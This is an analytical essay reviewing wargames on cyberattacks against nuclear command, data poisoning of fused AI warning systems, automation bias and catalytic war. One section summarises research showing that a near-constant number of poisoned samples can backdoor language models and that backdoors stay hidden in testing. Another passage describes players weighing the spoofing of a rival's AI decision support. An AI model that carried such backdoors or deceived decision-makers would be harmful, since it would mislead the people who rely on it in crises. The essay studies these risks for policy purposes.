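Some of this confidence came from believing the briefing, which gave a high probability of success. Teams whose plans contradicted their briefings are better evidence of overconfidence. Nearly a third of the teams without an exploit planned a cyberattack on Other State's NC3, although according to their handouts they had no access. Some teams with a vulnerability planned to repair it, although nobody knew where it was or how to fix it. Players seem to have arrived already believing that their own side could hack an opponent and stop attacks on its own systems.

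### Vulnerability and restraint

No team in the game that had only the vulnerability launched a nuclear attack, and no team's plan connected such an attack with fear about its own vulnerability. Many scholars had expected the vulnerability to be the greater danger, because leaders who fear that they are about to lose control of their weapons have a reason to fire first. Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, had given this warning in the 1980s about threats to the superpowers' command systems.

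Schneider and colleagues go further and conclude that vulnerability encouraged restraint. In the surveys, 60 per cent of players on vulnerability-only teams said it did after the first scenario and 48 per cent after the second. But the teams with neither handout did not use nuclear weapons either, so vulnerability could not have reduced nuclear use in the game. The conclusion rests on players' accounts of their own motives, which people do not always judge well. The absence of first strikes also does not show that such teams would never attack. If 12 per cent of all such teams would, a sample of 23 would still contain no attacks about one time in twenty.

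The vulnerability deterred some teams from using the exploit while the crisis was mild. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of teams with only the exploit attacked Other State's NC3, about twice the share among teams that also had a vulnerability. This restraint disappeared in the second scenario, when a cyberattack on nuclear command would be most dangerous, and 92 per cent of the teams with both used the exploit. One of them reasoned that its own NC3 must already be compromised, so it should attack the other side's to gain time.

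### Delegation, automation and two kinds of unintended war

Schneider and colleagues link exploits to inadvertent nuclear use and vulnerabilities to accidental use. Nuclear use is inadvertent when leaders deliberately take steps that they do not expect to cause a nuclear war, and the other side responds with nuclear weapons. For example, a state with an exploit blocks its rival's launch system and bombs its missile bases. The rival sees that it is losing its arsenal, may regain control for a moment, and fires what it has left. Nuclear use is accidental when a weapon goes off without a decision by the leadership, because a machine malfunctions or a junior commander misreads events. Leaders make accidental use more likely when they respond to a vulnerability by loosening their own control.

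The game shows only the beginning of each path. Nobody played Other State, so nobody had to decide whether to fire under attack, and no delegated commander or automatic system had to act. For the later steps, Schneider and colleagues rely on earlier research on alerts, delegation and automation.

One team with both handouts, playing the milder scenario, planned to loosen control by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch a nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the team's NC3. It also planned to tell Other State about this. Under that plan, a commander who mistook a network failure for sabotage could have started a nuclear war, believing the launch was authorized.

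Other teams preferred to rely on automation. One wrote about stressing "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, and another wanted to protect its NC3 by making it autonomous. A team that had only a vulnerability planned to cut off Other State's NC3 and announce publicly that all its own nuclear sites, including submarines, could launch by themselves if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

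The strategic argument for these plans was that announcing them would deter a rival. An exploit that blocks orders from the capital is worthless against forces that need no orders, so a rival who learns of the delegation has less reason to use the exploit. But the arrangement has to remain safe through every false alarm and communications failure of the crisis, so the players removed a weakness their enemy might exploit by accepting one that could kill them even if the enemy did nothing.

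Neither delegation nor automation was on the list of sixteen actions, so the teams thought of them unprompted. This strengthens their plans as evidence about delegation for fear of losing control, but makes it hard to say how common such plans were. Schneider and colleagues write of "many teams" but give no count by treatment, and a team could have delegated authority without mentioning it. The game shows that some people choose delegation or automation when they learn that their command system is vulnerable, but not how much more often they do so than people who think their system is sound. A new version could list both options, though that might give the idea to players who would not otherwise have had it.

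### From hacking to deception

This game was about a cyberattack that stopped weapons from launching. The attack did not falsify a warning, corrupt data or mislead an adviser, and the experiment did not include AI in either state's command system. Applying the results to AI takes further argument, which is easier to make for the findings about the attacker than for those about the victim.

Like the exploit, a way to corrupt a rival's warning software would be a secret tool aimed at nuclear command that might stop working at any time. The players' reasons for using the exploit would also apply to it. But deception would be more dangerous for the attacker than the exploit, because a deceived rival can still launch. Players were confident in the exploit even though they knew it might fail, which gives little reason to think leaders would weigh that added danger carefully.

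The restraint of vulnerable teams is much less likely to carry over to false alarms. Several players held back because they doubted that their nuclear weapons would work. "We didn't think we'd be able to," one wrote. Leaders who receive a false warning from a corrupted AI system would not have this reason for caution, because their weapons work and they mistakenly believe they have cause to use them. The vulnerable teams also knew about their weakness, while a deception succeeds only if the victim is unaware of it.

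Leaders who distrust the AI in a central command post might well delegate authority to human commanders elsewhere. Delegating it to another machine seems an odd response to distrust of machines, but some players did so in response to hacking, which was also odd.

### Twenty-nine players and a rival's AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which had run the sensor exercises of 2019, held its own randomised game in early 2023 to test whether knowledge of a rival's AI would change how players handled a crisis between nuclear powers. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises that its Futures Lab ran with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security.

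Players acted for Green State, an ally of Orange State. Orange State has a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival of Green State. Purple State followed a script that made the crisis worse whatever the players did, but the players did not know this.

The organisers divided players at random into two groups and sent them to different rooms. The groups' briefings differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI. One group knew how capable it was compared with Green State's. The other knew that Purple State had AI but not how far its military and leaders relied on it. An even split would have put 14 or 15 players in each group. Judging by the first-round figures, the analysis covered about 13 in each, since every player made three choices and 14 choices were 36 per cent of one group's total, which must therefore have been about 39.

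The game had three rounds. In the first, players picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded by how escalatory they were. In the second, Purple State fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four Green State advisers. In the third, Purple State used conventional weapons against Green State's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened nuclear use. In both later rounds, players chose a military response and which part of Purple State's "battle network" to attack. A battle network is the sensors, communications, data processing, decision systems and weapons a modern force fights with.

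CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose in the first round or in how forceful those responses were on average. The groups also didn't differ significantly in which parts of the network they wanted to attack, or in the risk of nuclear escalation they saw in the second and third rounds. CSIS therefore reported as its first main finding that AI capabilities had "no observable effect on strategy". Players in both groups combined diplomacy with other measures and looked for ways to slow the crisis down.

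The second main finding was that AI will change how nuclear powers fight below the nuclear threshold, because they will target each other's battle networks. Each side will want to disable the algorithms that give its rival an advantage, but blinding the rival completely might set off an automatic retaliation system like the Soviet "dead hand". CSIS concluded that governments will need much better intelligence about where their rivals use AI. This forecast draws more on the players' discussions and the analysts' reasoning than on any measured difference. The targeting choices did not differ significantly between the groups.

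Those discussions are still the part of the study closest to the manipulation of AI. Players who knew Purple State's capabilities considered ways to "spoof and confuse" the software that helped its senior leaders understand the crisis. They hoped to slow Purple State down and give humans time to respond. They were more reluctant to attack its data centres, which often share sites with civilian energy and telecommunications systems. In the group that didn't know Purple State's capabilities, some players thought attacking communications was dangerous because an algorithm cut off from new information would keep giving outdated advice.

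Without anyone suggesting an attack on nuclear command, experienced officials moved towards deceiving a nuclear-armed rival's decision support, which they saw as a moderate option. They did not see the result because Purple State's script did not account for the deception. A deceived leadership might hesitate, but it might also act quickly on the false information, or discover the deception and assume that a larger attack was coming.

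One measured difference was statistically significant. After the large strikes of the third round, players who knew about Purple State's AI mostly preferred limited military strikes that left a way out. Those who did not know chose a more aggressive conventional response. They argued for escalating to de-escalate, and hoped that a hard strike would make up for what they did not understand about their opponent.

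### Whether "no observable effect" means no effect

A study with 29 players can easily miss a large effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a yes-or-no choice, it is roughly Φ(|*p* − *q*|/SE − 1.96), where *p* and *q* are the true shares in the two groups, SE is the standard error of their difference and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that knowledge of a rival's AI cut the share of players choosing a forceful response from 65 to 35 per cent, which would matter a great deal in a real crisis. With 14 or 15 players in each group, the standard error is about 18 points and the power about 40 per cent.

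Researchers would need about 40 players in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and nearly 400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 10 points. CSIS's graded scales give somewhat more information than yes-or-no answers, but not enough to close a gap of that size.

Discussion within each room reduces statistical power further, even though players made their own choices. If players sit in rooms of *m* people and the correlation between choices in the same room is ρ, then *N* players count as about *N*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent players. With four rooms of about seven players and a modest correlation of 0.2, CSIS's 29 players would count as only about 13.

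The first round also shows a hint of a difference. Players who knew about Purple State's AI made 14 of their choices at the third of six levels of escalation, and those who did not know made 23. They also made fewer choices at the lowest level, 4 compared with 10. The gap at the third level would be barely significant if all the choices were independent, but they were not, because each player made three. Testing six levels separately also gives six chances of finding a difference by luck. The result is too uncertain to rely on, but it is a reason to repeat the game with more people.

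The same caution applies to the third round. CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of six would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The uninformed group's more aggressive response is more believable because it fits what its members said in discussion, but it is still one positive result among several tests on a very small sample.

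Both groups faced a rival that used AI, and they differed only in what they knew about it. CSIS presents the result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, and concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The comparison cannot support either claim, because no group faced a rival without AI, and a larger sample would not fix this. CSIS recommends adding such a group in future, along with more players and more people from outside the United States.

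Schneider and colleagues had a much better sample, but it was uneven. Some sessions had only two or three teams, too few to cover every combination of handouts, so differences between, say, naval officers and students could affect the comparisons. In slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict research, Andrew Reddie, one of the designers of SIGNAL, lists biased samples and data that other researchers cannot see among the general problems of wargames. Schneider and colleagues, however, have published their replication files, and the Hoover Institution offers the facilitators' script and handouts to anyone who wants to run the game.

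Players in both studies had nothing real to lose. Comparing groups removes part of this problem, because if everyone is a little too bold in a game, the boldness affects all groups alike. Comparison does not help, however, when the game fails to reproduce the factor under study. The argument that vulnerability leads to a first strike depends on fear, and a three-hour game produces very little fear. The absence of panicked first strikes is therefore the result in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* that invented stakes could most easily have distorted. Players also showed plenty of overconfidence, which does not depend on fear, but it remains uncertain whether leaders would feel as sure of an exploit with their own cities at risk.

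### Where the two studies seem to disagree

The studies appear to contradict each other about the effect of uncertainty. In the hacking game, players who were sure of an advantage took the greatest risks, while those who doubted their own command system said the doubt held them back. In the CSIS game, however, players who knew less about their rival's AI attacked more forcefully.

The difference in treatments can explain this. The players in the hacking game doubted whether their own weapons would work, which is a good reason to avoid a fight. CSIS's players had no such doubts, but they were unsure how a rival's machines would interpret their moves. They feared that a subtle signal would go unnoticed, so they sent an unmistakable one. These two kinds of uncertainty can push the same person in opposite directions. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the CSIS result may be a fluke.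 A game that varied both kinds of uncertainty at once, with a hundred or more teams, could settle it.

It is also unsurprising that one technology seemed to change behaviour and the other did not, because Schneider and colleagues gave players a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, while CSIS changed an intelligence estimate. In the hacking game, the exploit raised the share of teams using nuclear weapons from zero to about 16 per cent, and a study with 29 players would usually have missed an effect of that size as well.

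Their disagreement about automation is harder to explain away. CSIS writes that no senior national security leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. This was the analysts' expectation, which their game could not test because its menus offered only responses directed at Purple State. Players in the hacking game described their plans in their own words, and some chose to take humans out of the decision to launch. Not all of these players were senior, and none faced real consequences, but they made the choice without prompting after reading one page about a weakness in their command system.

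## The 2023 exercise on attacks against AI in nuclear command

The BOUNDAR(ies) exercise included a round on advising or deciding with AI while an enemy is attacking that AI. Players in the hacking game knew that an enemy might be inside their command system, and some of CSIS's players knew how capable a rival's AI was, but neither group had to use its own AI while an enemy was attacking it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which later published the primer by Saltini and colleagues, ran BOUNDAR(ies) as part of a study for the US State Department. The main public account is *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* by Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023).

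### Six rounds and four invented countries

The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance sponsored the study, and Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, helped with the research. Wehsener and colleagues thought earlier researchers had described the weaknesses of nuclear command systems at length but had hardly considered when an enemy would attack them or what would happen next. Besides the exercise, they held roundtables and workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington. Senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office took part in the project, as did AI researchers, particularly those who work on safety.

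Players acted as national security advisers to a country's leader during a crisis involving four fictional countries. The designers limited the technology to applications that already existed or seemed likely soon. They originally planned six rounds.

| Round | Subject | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integration | AI enters nuclear command |
| 1.5 | Adversary matching | A rival tries to match and outdo the players' AI |
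| 2 | Data fusion | The systems from round 1 feed one combined stream |
| 3 | Decision support | The combined stream feeds an algorithm that supports leaders' decisions |
| 3.5 | Attacks on decision support | The decision support comes under attack |
| 4 | Targeting | Targeting becomes part of the decision-support system |

The order matters because each system takes its data from the one before. Data poisoned at the start could pass into the fused stream, then into the advice to leaders, and finally into the choice of targets. Players sometimes had to decide whether to develop and deploy an AI system, and sometimes had to respond to a crisis in which one was already running.

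Very little else about the design is public, including what the attack in round 3.5 consisted of and how the players responded. Wehsener and colleagues promise the full design documentation in an appendix, but the appendix contains only scales of confidence-building measures. The Institute for Security and Technology has no design documents on its web page for the study, and the copy of the report it uploaded in October 2024 lists the same single appendix. No public version seems to exist, although the institute did publish the scenario text for an April 2025 workshop in its *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025). Nobody outside the institute can therefore rerun BOUNDAR(ies), while the handouts for the hacking game are available to anyone.

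The results are also hard to weigh. Wehsener and colleagues do not say how many people played or how many made each choice. They attribute worries and proposals to "participants" or "some participants", without saying how many people that means. They worked under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to repeat what was said at a meeting but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot tell whether a fear came from a former official or a machine-learning researcher. The rule would still have allowed the organisers to publish a tally.

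The exercise's purpose may have influenced what players said. The organisers wanted to provoke a discussion of confidence-building measures, and they note that players kept raising ways to build confidence in AI, "as we had hoped". That finding deserves less weight than those the organisers had no obvious reason to encourage, such as a dispute over one of the software tools. Rautenbach, writing about an IST tabletop exercise on this subject, found it useful but did not count it as experimental wargaming. BOUNDAR(ies) had no comparison group, so nobody can say what its players would have done with sound data or without AI.

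Wehsener and colleagues write that their interviews, panels and exercise "validated many well-established risks", but "validated" is too strong. A single exercise of this kind can show that well-informed people take a danger seriously and where in the system they expect it. Most of the findings on manipulation are fears and proposals that players voiced, and hardly any describe what the players did.

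### Poisoned data in a fused stream

Data poisoning was one of the players' major fears. They often asked how they could be certain that no one had poisoned their own systems' data, and they worried most when policymakers depended on a single system fed by several fused data streams.

The likely reason, according to the background analysis by Wehsener and colleagues, is that analysts and policymakers often see only the output of such a system and do not know which data produced it or whether someone has manipulated those data. When sources remain separate, a contradiction between two of them is a warning that one is wrong. Such a contradiction allowed officers to reject the false attack of November 1979. Fusion software is supposed to settle contradictions before anyone sees the picture, which is convenient in normal times but removes the clue that officers would need most after a successful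 attack on the data.

An attacker could poison a system other than a warning sensor and still influence nuclear decisions. Shanahan points out that seemingly unrelated applications, such as the image recognition in Project Maven or a language model that helps with mission analysis, can amplify the effect of other inputs on those decisions. For example, a poisoned image model might flag unusual movement at a missile base, which would make an ambiguous radar track look more alarming than it would alone.

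Some players proposed that, after a suspected breach, the government work back to the last datasets it trusted. They also asked whether this was technically feasible, and Wehsener and colleagues report no answer.

The doubt was justified. If the training data is poisoned, engineers have to find out when the tampering began, retrain the system on a clean copy from before that date, and test it again. In Hays's scenario the poisoning starts months before the confrontation, so the last clean copy could be old. If the live data is poisoned, an earlier dataset doesn't help, because it cannot show whether missiles are in the air now. Going back to trusted data is a reasonable repair in peacetime, but with 15 to 30 minutes to decide, the nearest equivalent would be to bypass the fusion software and read the sensors directly. That would require direct lines that still exist and staff who still know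 how to interpret the readings.

### How easily poisoning succeeds

Research published since the exercise makes the players' fear look more reasonable, at least for language models. These models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where outsiders can alter it. Many people had found this scale reassuring, because if an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the amount would be unrealistically large for a large model.

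*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) undermines this assumption. Its experiments tested backdoors, a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), even though the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

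The same result implies that poisoned examples are harder to find in larger datasets. If the clean data grow twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, someone inspecting examples at random would have to check about twenty times as many to find one. Testing the finished model may not help much either, because a backdoored model behaves normally until it encounters the trigger, which the testers do not know. Researchers have clearer evidence that poisoning can succeed than of how often a careful defender would catch it.

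These results should not be applied directly to missile warning, where the software uses satellite and radar data from closed military networks. An attacker would need an insider, a compromised supplier or some other way in. The largest model in the experiments was also small by 2026 standards. The results apply much more directly to the general-purpose language models that US agencies are trying out for analysis and office work. If one of these models had a backdoor, nuclear planners who did not know the model had helped write an assessment would have no reason to look for the backdoor.

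### What a double alarm is worth

In the earlier invented example, two independent sensors each give a false alarm with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so both do with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. We now also assume that the prior probability of a real attack (its probability before any alarm) is 1 in 10,000, and that both sensors detect a real attack with a probability of 0.98.

Let *a* be the prior probability of an attack and *f* the probability of a false double alarm when there is no attack. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an attack is under way after both sensors have reported one is

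0.98*a* / [0.98*a* + (1 − *a*)*f*].

With *f* at 1 in 1,000,000, about 99 per cent of double alarms would be real. In 100 million such periods, there would be 10,000 real attacks, and both sensors would detect 9,800 of them. There would also be about 100 false double alarms.

Now suppose that someone may have corrupted the fusion layer, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the corruption makes both sensors appear to report an attack. This adds about 10,000 false double alarms to the 100 accidental ones. False double alarms now slightly outnumber the 9,800 real attacks, so the probability of an attack after a double alarm falls to about 49 per cent.

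Leaders who do not know about the corruption will still treat a double alarm as 99 per cent certain, when the probability that it is real is close to 50 per cent.

A real attack is more likely in a crisis. If the prior rises to 1 in 100 and the chance of a forged double alarm stays at 1 in 10,000, belief in a real attack after the alarm goes back up to 99 per cent. But a forger would choose a crisis too. If the chance of a forgery also rises to 1 in 100, belief falls to about 50 per cent again. Once forgery is much more likely than an accidental double alarm, belief depends mainly on how likely forgery is compared with a real attack, and intelligence agencies would have great difficulty estimating either probability.

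Officers can regain most of the confidence lost to the corruption if they can read both sensors directly, without going through the fusion layer. If both sensors still show an attack, the probability that it is real returns to 99 per cent. If they show nothing, the alarm is almost certainly false. The calculation assumes that the direct lines are reliable and that someone has time to use them.

### The liar's dividend

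The term "liar's dividend" usually means the advantage that dishonest people gain from the existence of convincing fakes, which lets them dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Wehsener and colleagues apply the term to attackers who poison the data that algorithms take in, and say this could cause paralysis or inadvertent escalation.

The example above shows how the dividend could arise without a successful forgery. If nobody has touched the fusion software but leaders believe there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a forged double alarm, they will give a genuine alarm the same 49 per cent probability as if the corruption were real. An attacker could create this doubt with a minor intrusion that the victim discovers, or perhaps just with a credible boast. Either is much easier than faking an attack that agrees with two kinds of sensor.

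Leaders who put the chance of an attack at 49 per cent may be paralysed, since they have good reason neither to retaliate nor to relax. Escalation is less direct. They might raise the alert of their forces while they check, or hand authority to junior commanders in case the next alarm is real, and a rival would see some of this activity. Wehsener and colleagues list the dividend among the risks that their study supported, but their evidence is that experts found the danger credible, and they describe no moment when players froze or escalated because of it.

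Players also worried that if a system lacked credibility, policymakers might mistrust it when it was correct and trust it when it was incorrect. General suspicion cannot prevent this, because it makes people less likely to believe true alarms as well as false ones. Telling them apart requires evidence that the attacker could not have tampered with.

One former senior US official in the study said, "stability comes from confidence, uncertainty decreases stability". The restraint of vulnerable teams in the hacking game is consistent with this, because those teams doubted their own weapons. Poisoned warning data would instead make leaders doubt whether missiles were arriving.

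According to Wehsener and colleagues, Russian doctrine treats any attack on nuclear command as a possible justification for nuclear use, and the Russian military worries about both data poisoning and failing to notice a real attack. A state that tampered with Russian data only to sow confusion would therefore risk a nuclear response if Moscow took the tampering as preparation for war.

### Confidence in people and machines

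According to Wehsener and colleagues, perhaps the most pronounced result was how much players discounted information from AI decision-support tools. Players expressed more confidence in human sources. The study did not measure this difference in confidence, and Wehsener and colleagues recommend measuring it.

Some players said that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report but not how much to doubt an algorithm's output. They also thought a person could explain and defend a conclusion in a way a machine could not. Several others objected that people probably overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence.

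The objection matters because preferring human sources protects leaders only if those sources do not themselves rely on the suspect machine. An analyst who has studied the machine's manipulated output may brief the president on it in good faith. The president may then trust information that he would have questioned if he had seen it on a screen. BOUNDAR(ies) asked players to compare human and machine sources, but in a real command centre the two may be hard to tell apart.

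The exercise may also have exaggerated players' distrust. The AI researchers questioned whether the invented systems were realistic. The policymakers could not tell which features were implausible, but they distrusted the systems because they were hard to understand. Players complained that accuracy statistics were missing and that military testing lacked openness. A government that had tested its system well could supply some of these statistics, and its leaders might then trust the system more than the players trusted the invented ones.

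The mix of participants probably also made the players more alert to poisoning than a cabinet would be. Wehsener and colleagues believe that a group of decision-makers with little technical knowledge would have produced very different results, because the AI researchers knew what to ask. Leaders in a real crisis might have no such researcher beside them.

The word "explainable" also caused confusion. AI researchers use it for technical methods that help people understand how a model produced an output. Policymakers often meant that an expert should be able to describe to them how the model had reached its conclusion. An engineer could truthfully tell a minister that a warning was explainable, and the minister could misunderstand, with little time in a nuclear crisis to clear up the confusion.

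### Leaving the system on

Players who distrusted many of the systems were still willing to keep them on during the crisis to measure how accurate and reliable the outputs were. Some were willing to test AI in this way but not to act on it. Some players also suggested treating the systems as demonstrations rather than finished tools, and signaling to the adversary that the systems were still in research and development.

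A crisis is a poor time for such a trial of a warning system. The serious alarms of 1979 and 1980 were all false, so running the software alongside the officers could have shown how well it rejected false attacks, but not whether it would recognise a real one. Good performance over several days would not rule out corruption either, since a backdoor may stay inactive until its trigger appears. Advisers who saw a prediction of attack on a screen probably could not set it aside just because the system was officially on trial. The adversary would also have to take the government's word that the system had no influence on decisions.

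Players soon began to worry about the adversary's AI as well. They feared that rivals would rush systems into service without proper testing and do too little about their biases, and that such systems might fail even without being attacked. If IST's players were right, spoofing a nuclear rival's decision support would be riskier than the CSIS players who considered it had assumed, because the attacker could not predict how a badly tested system would respond.

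Distrust also made some players willing to move resources from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. Wehsener and colleagues found this interesting but did not pursue it. The shift would reduce one danger but might increase another, since a rival may care more about additional missiles than about a cancelled algorithm, and hasty competition in delivery systems is also a form of instability.

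### CasX and DialY

Players distrusted some AI tools more than others. Of the two invented tools in the targeting part of the exercise, they regarded CasX, an algorithm meant to limit casualties, as fairly unproblematic. DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation, was far more controversial. Some players thought it might suit conventional operations better, or would be useful if it offered options for reducing risk.

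The distinction is defensible because analysts can check a casualty estimate against population data and the known effects of weapons, while an estimate of escalation risk depends on what a foreign leader will do next, which nobody can check in advance. Players may also have disliked the idea of a president relying on a number to judge how far he could safely go.

Still, the players' easy acceptance of CasX is a little worrying. They may have examined it less critically because its purpose is humane. Corrupted data could make it understate the deaths a strike would cause, making the strike look more acceptable to a leader trying to be careful. Players in the 2019 CSIS sensor exercises were similarly quick to accept analysis software that could mislead its users. The evidence is thin, because Wehsener and colleagues do not report how many players supported either tool or what the discussion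 of CasX covered.

The AI researchers' most useful contribution was to distinguish two ways of using a tool's output. People can use the software to generate hypotheses, in which case someone must verify any suggestion that an attack is coming, or to verify hypotheses, in which case they treat its prediction as confirmed. Technical participants generally thought the first use was easier to defend. They wanted analysts to begin verifying a suggestion by examining how the system had reached it.

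Suppose software flags possible launch preparations at a missile base. If analysts use it to generate hypotheses, they then look for the preparations in other sources, and a false output wastes their time. If they use it for verification at the end of their analysis, they already suspect the preparations, and they stop looking when its output matches their suspicion. A poisoned output does much more harm in the second case, even though the software and the poisoning are the same.

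The difference disappears if the second source uses the same data as the first. An analyst who checks an alarm from the fusion software against a briefing based on the same fused data learns nothing new, and in the worked example the probability would stay at 49 per cent however many such briefings arrived. The advice to treat output as a hypothesis is therefore good only for a government that has kept some independent way to test it.

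### Experiments on automation bias

Players also warned that decision-makers might be prone to automation bias, or trusting AI too much, though the players themselves trusted AI less than human sources. Experiments have found both automation bias and the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when the evidence favours it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the large experiment closest to the military case. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised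 whether the adviser was human or AI, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in preparation, and whether the advice was right.

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants identifying aircraft changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was well tested, they switched most often for a human, but when it was still in preparation, they switched more often for the AI. The preference for people in BOUNDAR(ies) fits only the first result, because IST's players had little proof that their AI worked and still discounted it. The lower stakes of the survey may explain the difference, as Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as decisions became more serious.

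Reliance on the AI also varied with people's background in AI. The estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Wehsener and colleagues had wondered whether greater familiarity would help policymakers use AI sensibly. These results suggest that a short course might at first make them rely on it more, and that only much deeper knowledge would make them selective. The differences are small, though, and Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people their backgrounds, so something else about the experienced participants could explain them.

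Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because a person who switches after good advice has done the right thing. The participants also had reason to want help, since in the practice rounds, with clear images and no time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Horowitz and Kahn looked at accuracy separately and found that, among people with little confidence in their own ability, the share of switches that were for the better rose with their AI background, from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

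*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, uses a stricter test. It counts cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first identification and the participant then switched to the AI's answer. This is closer to the situation of an officer whose reading of a radar conflicts with the software's.

Medicine offers evidence from professional work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26 per cent more likely. If doctors would err in 20 out of 100 cases without the software, they would err in about 25 with wrong advice. The effect is moderate, since most doctors who would judge a case correctly on their own would still do so after bad advice.

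Expertise in the task at hand seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the studies that found bias used paid online participants with no stake in the task. When specialists did their own kind of work, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for warning officers, who examine sensor readings every day, but less so for presidents, and nobody alive is an expert in recognising a real nuclear attack. The survey also notes that many of the studies that found bias involved predictions, which are harder to judge. A tool like DialY produces only predictions.

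The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. In a command centre, the extra effort might be a call to a radar station while missiles may be on their way. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on time pressure, with some experiments finding more reliance on automation under time pressure and others less.

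The players in BOUNDAR(ies) wanted explainable systems. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), however, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, and they reduce it only when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A fluent explanation of a false warning might therefore make leaders more confident in the warning, unless they could quickly compare the explanation with the sensor data. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Warning officers could do this by recording their own reading of the sensors first, but that would take up some of the few minutes they have.

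Nearly all of this research concerns errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes them from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that it tested only errors of commission, and Horowitz and Kahn's participants were always shown an aircraft. The closest nuclear equivalent of an error of omission would be missing real missile tracks because a poisoned filter had removed them.

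In the worked example, suppose that corruption hides one real attack in ten. If neither sensor raises an alarm, the probability of an attack is about 1 in 100,000. In an uncorrupted system whose sensors each independently miss one attack in a hundred, it would be about 1 in 100 million. Corruption makes the probability a thousand times higher, but it is still so small at any given moment that officers who see no alarm would have no reason to check. BOUNDAR(ies) players feared wrong information from their AI and discussed how to verify it. Wehsener and colleagues report no discussion of how anyone would notice a missing warning.

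## Deception by third parties: exercises and cases, 2025 and 2026

Players in BOUNDAR(ies) worried about an enemy tampering with their AI. An outsider with less to lose from a nuclear war could also tamper with it. Strategists in the 1950s feared that such an outsider would be a small nuclear power. The newer fear is that a group with no nuclear weapons could start a conflict between two nuclear-armed states by feeding them false information.

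### Catalytic war, old and new

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some strategists thought a minor nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the catalyst that sets off a chemical reaction and is left unchanged. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, revived the idea in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). He takes the classic version from Donald Kobe's 1962 account, in which a third party attacks a nuclear power, the victim blames the wrong state, and a chain of retaliation follows. The minor power would be fairly safe while the superpowers ruined each other, and it might even dictate how the war ended.

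Sceptics argued that no sane government would take the risk, because the superpowers would almost certainly destroy a plotter whose role came to light. They also argued that the superpowers had improved their warning systems and their communications with each other, which made success unlikely. No catalytic war ever happened, which fits the sceptics' view but would also be true if nobody had seriously tried to start one.

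In Johnson's version, the outsiders are mainly terrorists, criminals and groups working for a state, and some of them would not fear retaliation. They do not need a warhead, because a false alert that looks like an imminent attack might be enough. His definition is also broader, covering any process by which a third party draws nuclear-armed rivals into a war or makes an existing confrontation larger or more intense. A rumour that worsens a crisis slightly would therefore count as catalytic. It is much easier to show that outsiders can worsen a crisis than that they can cause a nuclear war, and Johnson's examples mostly support the weaker claim.

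Johnson expects AI to aggravate four conditions. The first is the volume of information. The US Navy has reported being overwhelmed by data from its existing sensors, and AI tools would add more data that varies in reliability and is hard to trace to its source. The second is automation bias, which would come with automating nuclear command. The third is disinformation, which would become easier to produce and more convincing. The fourth is the number of nuclear rivalries. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 possible pairs. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but Johnson names four dangerous ones and suggests India and China as a fifth, whereas Kobe's generation had to think mainly about one.

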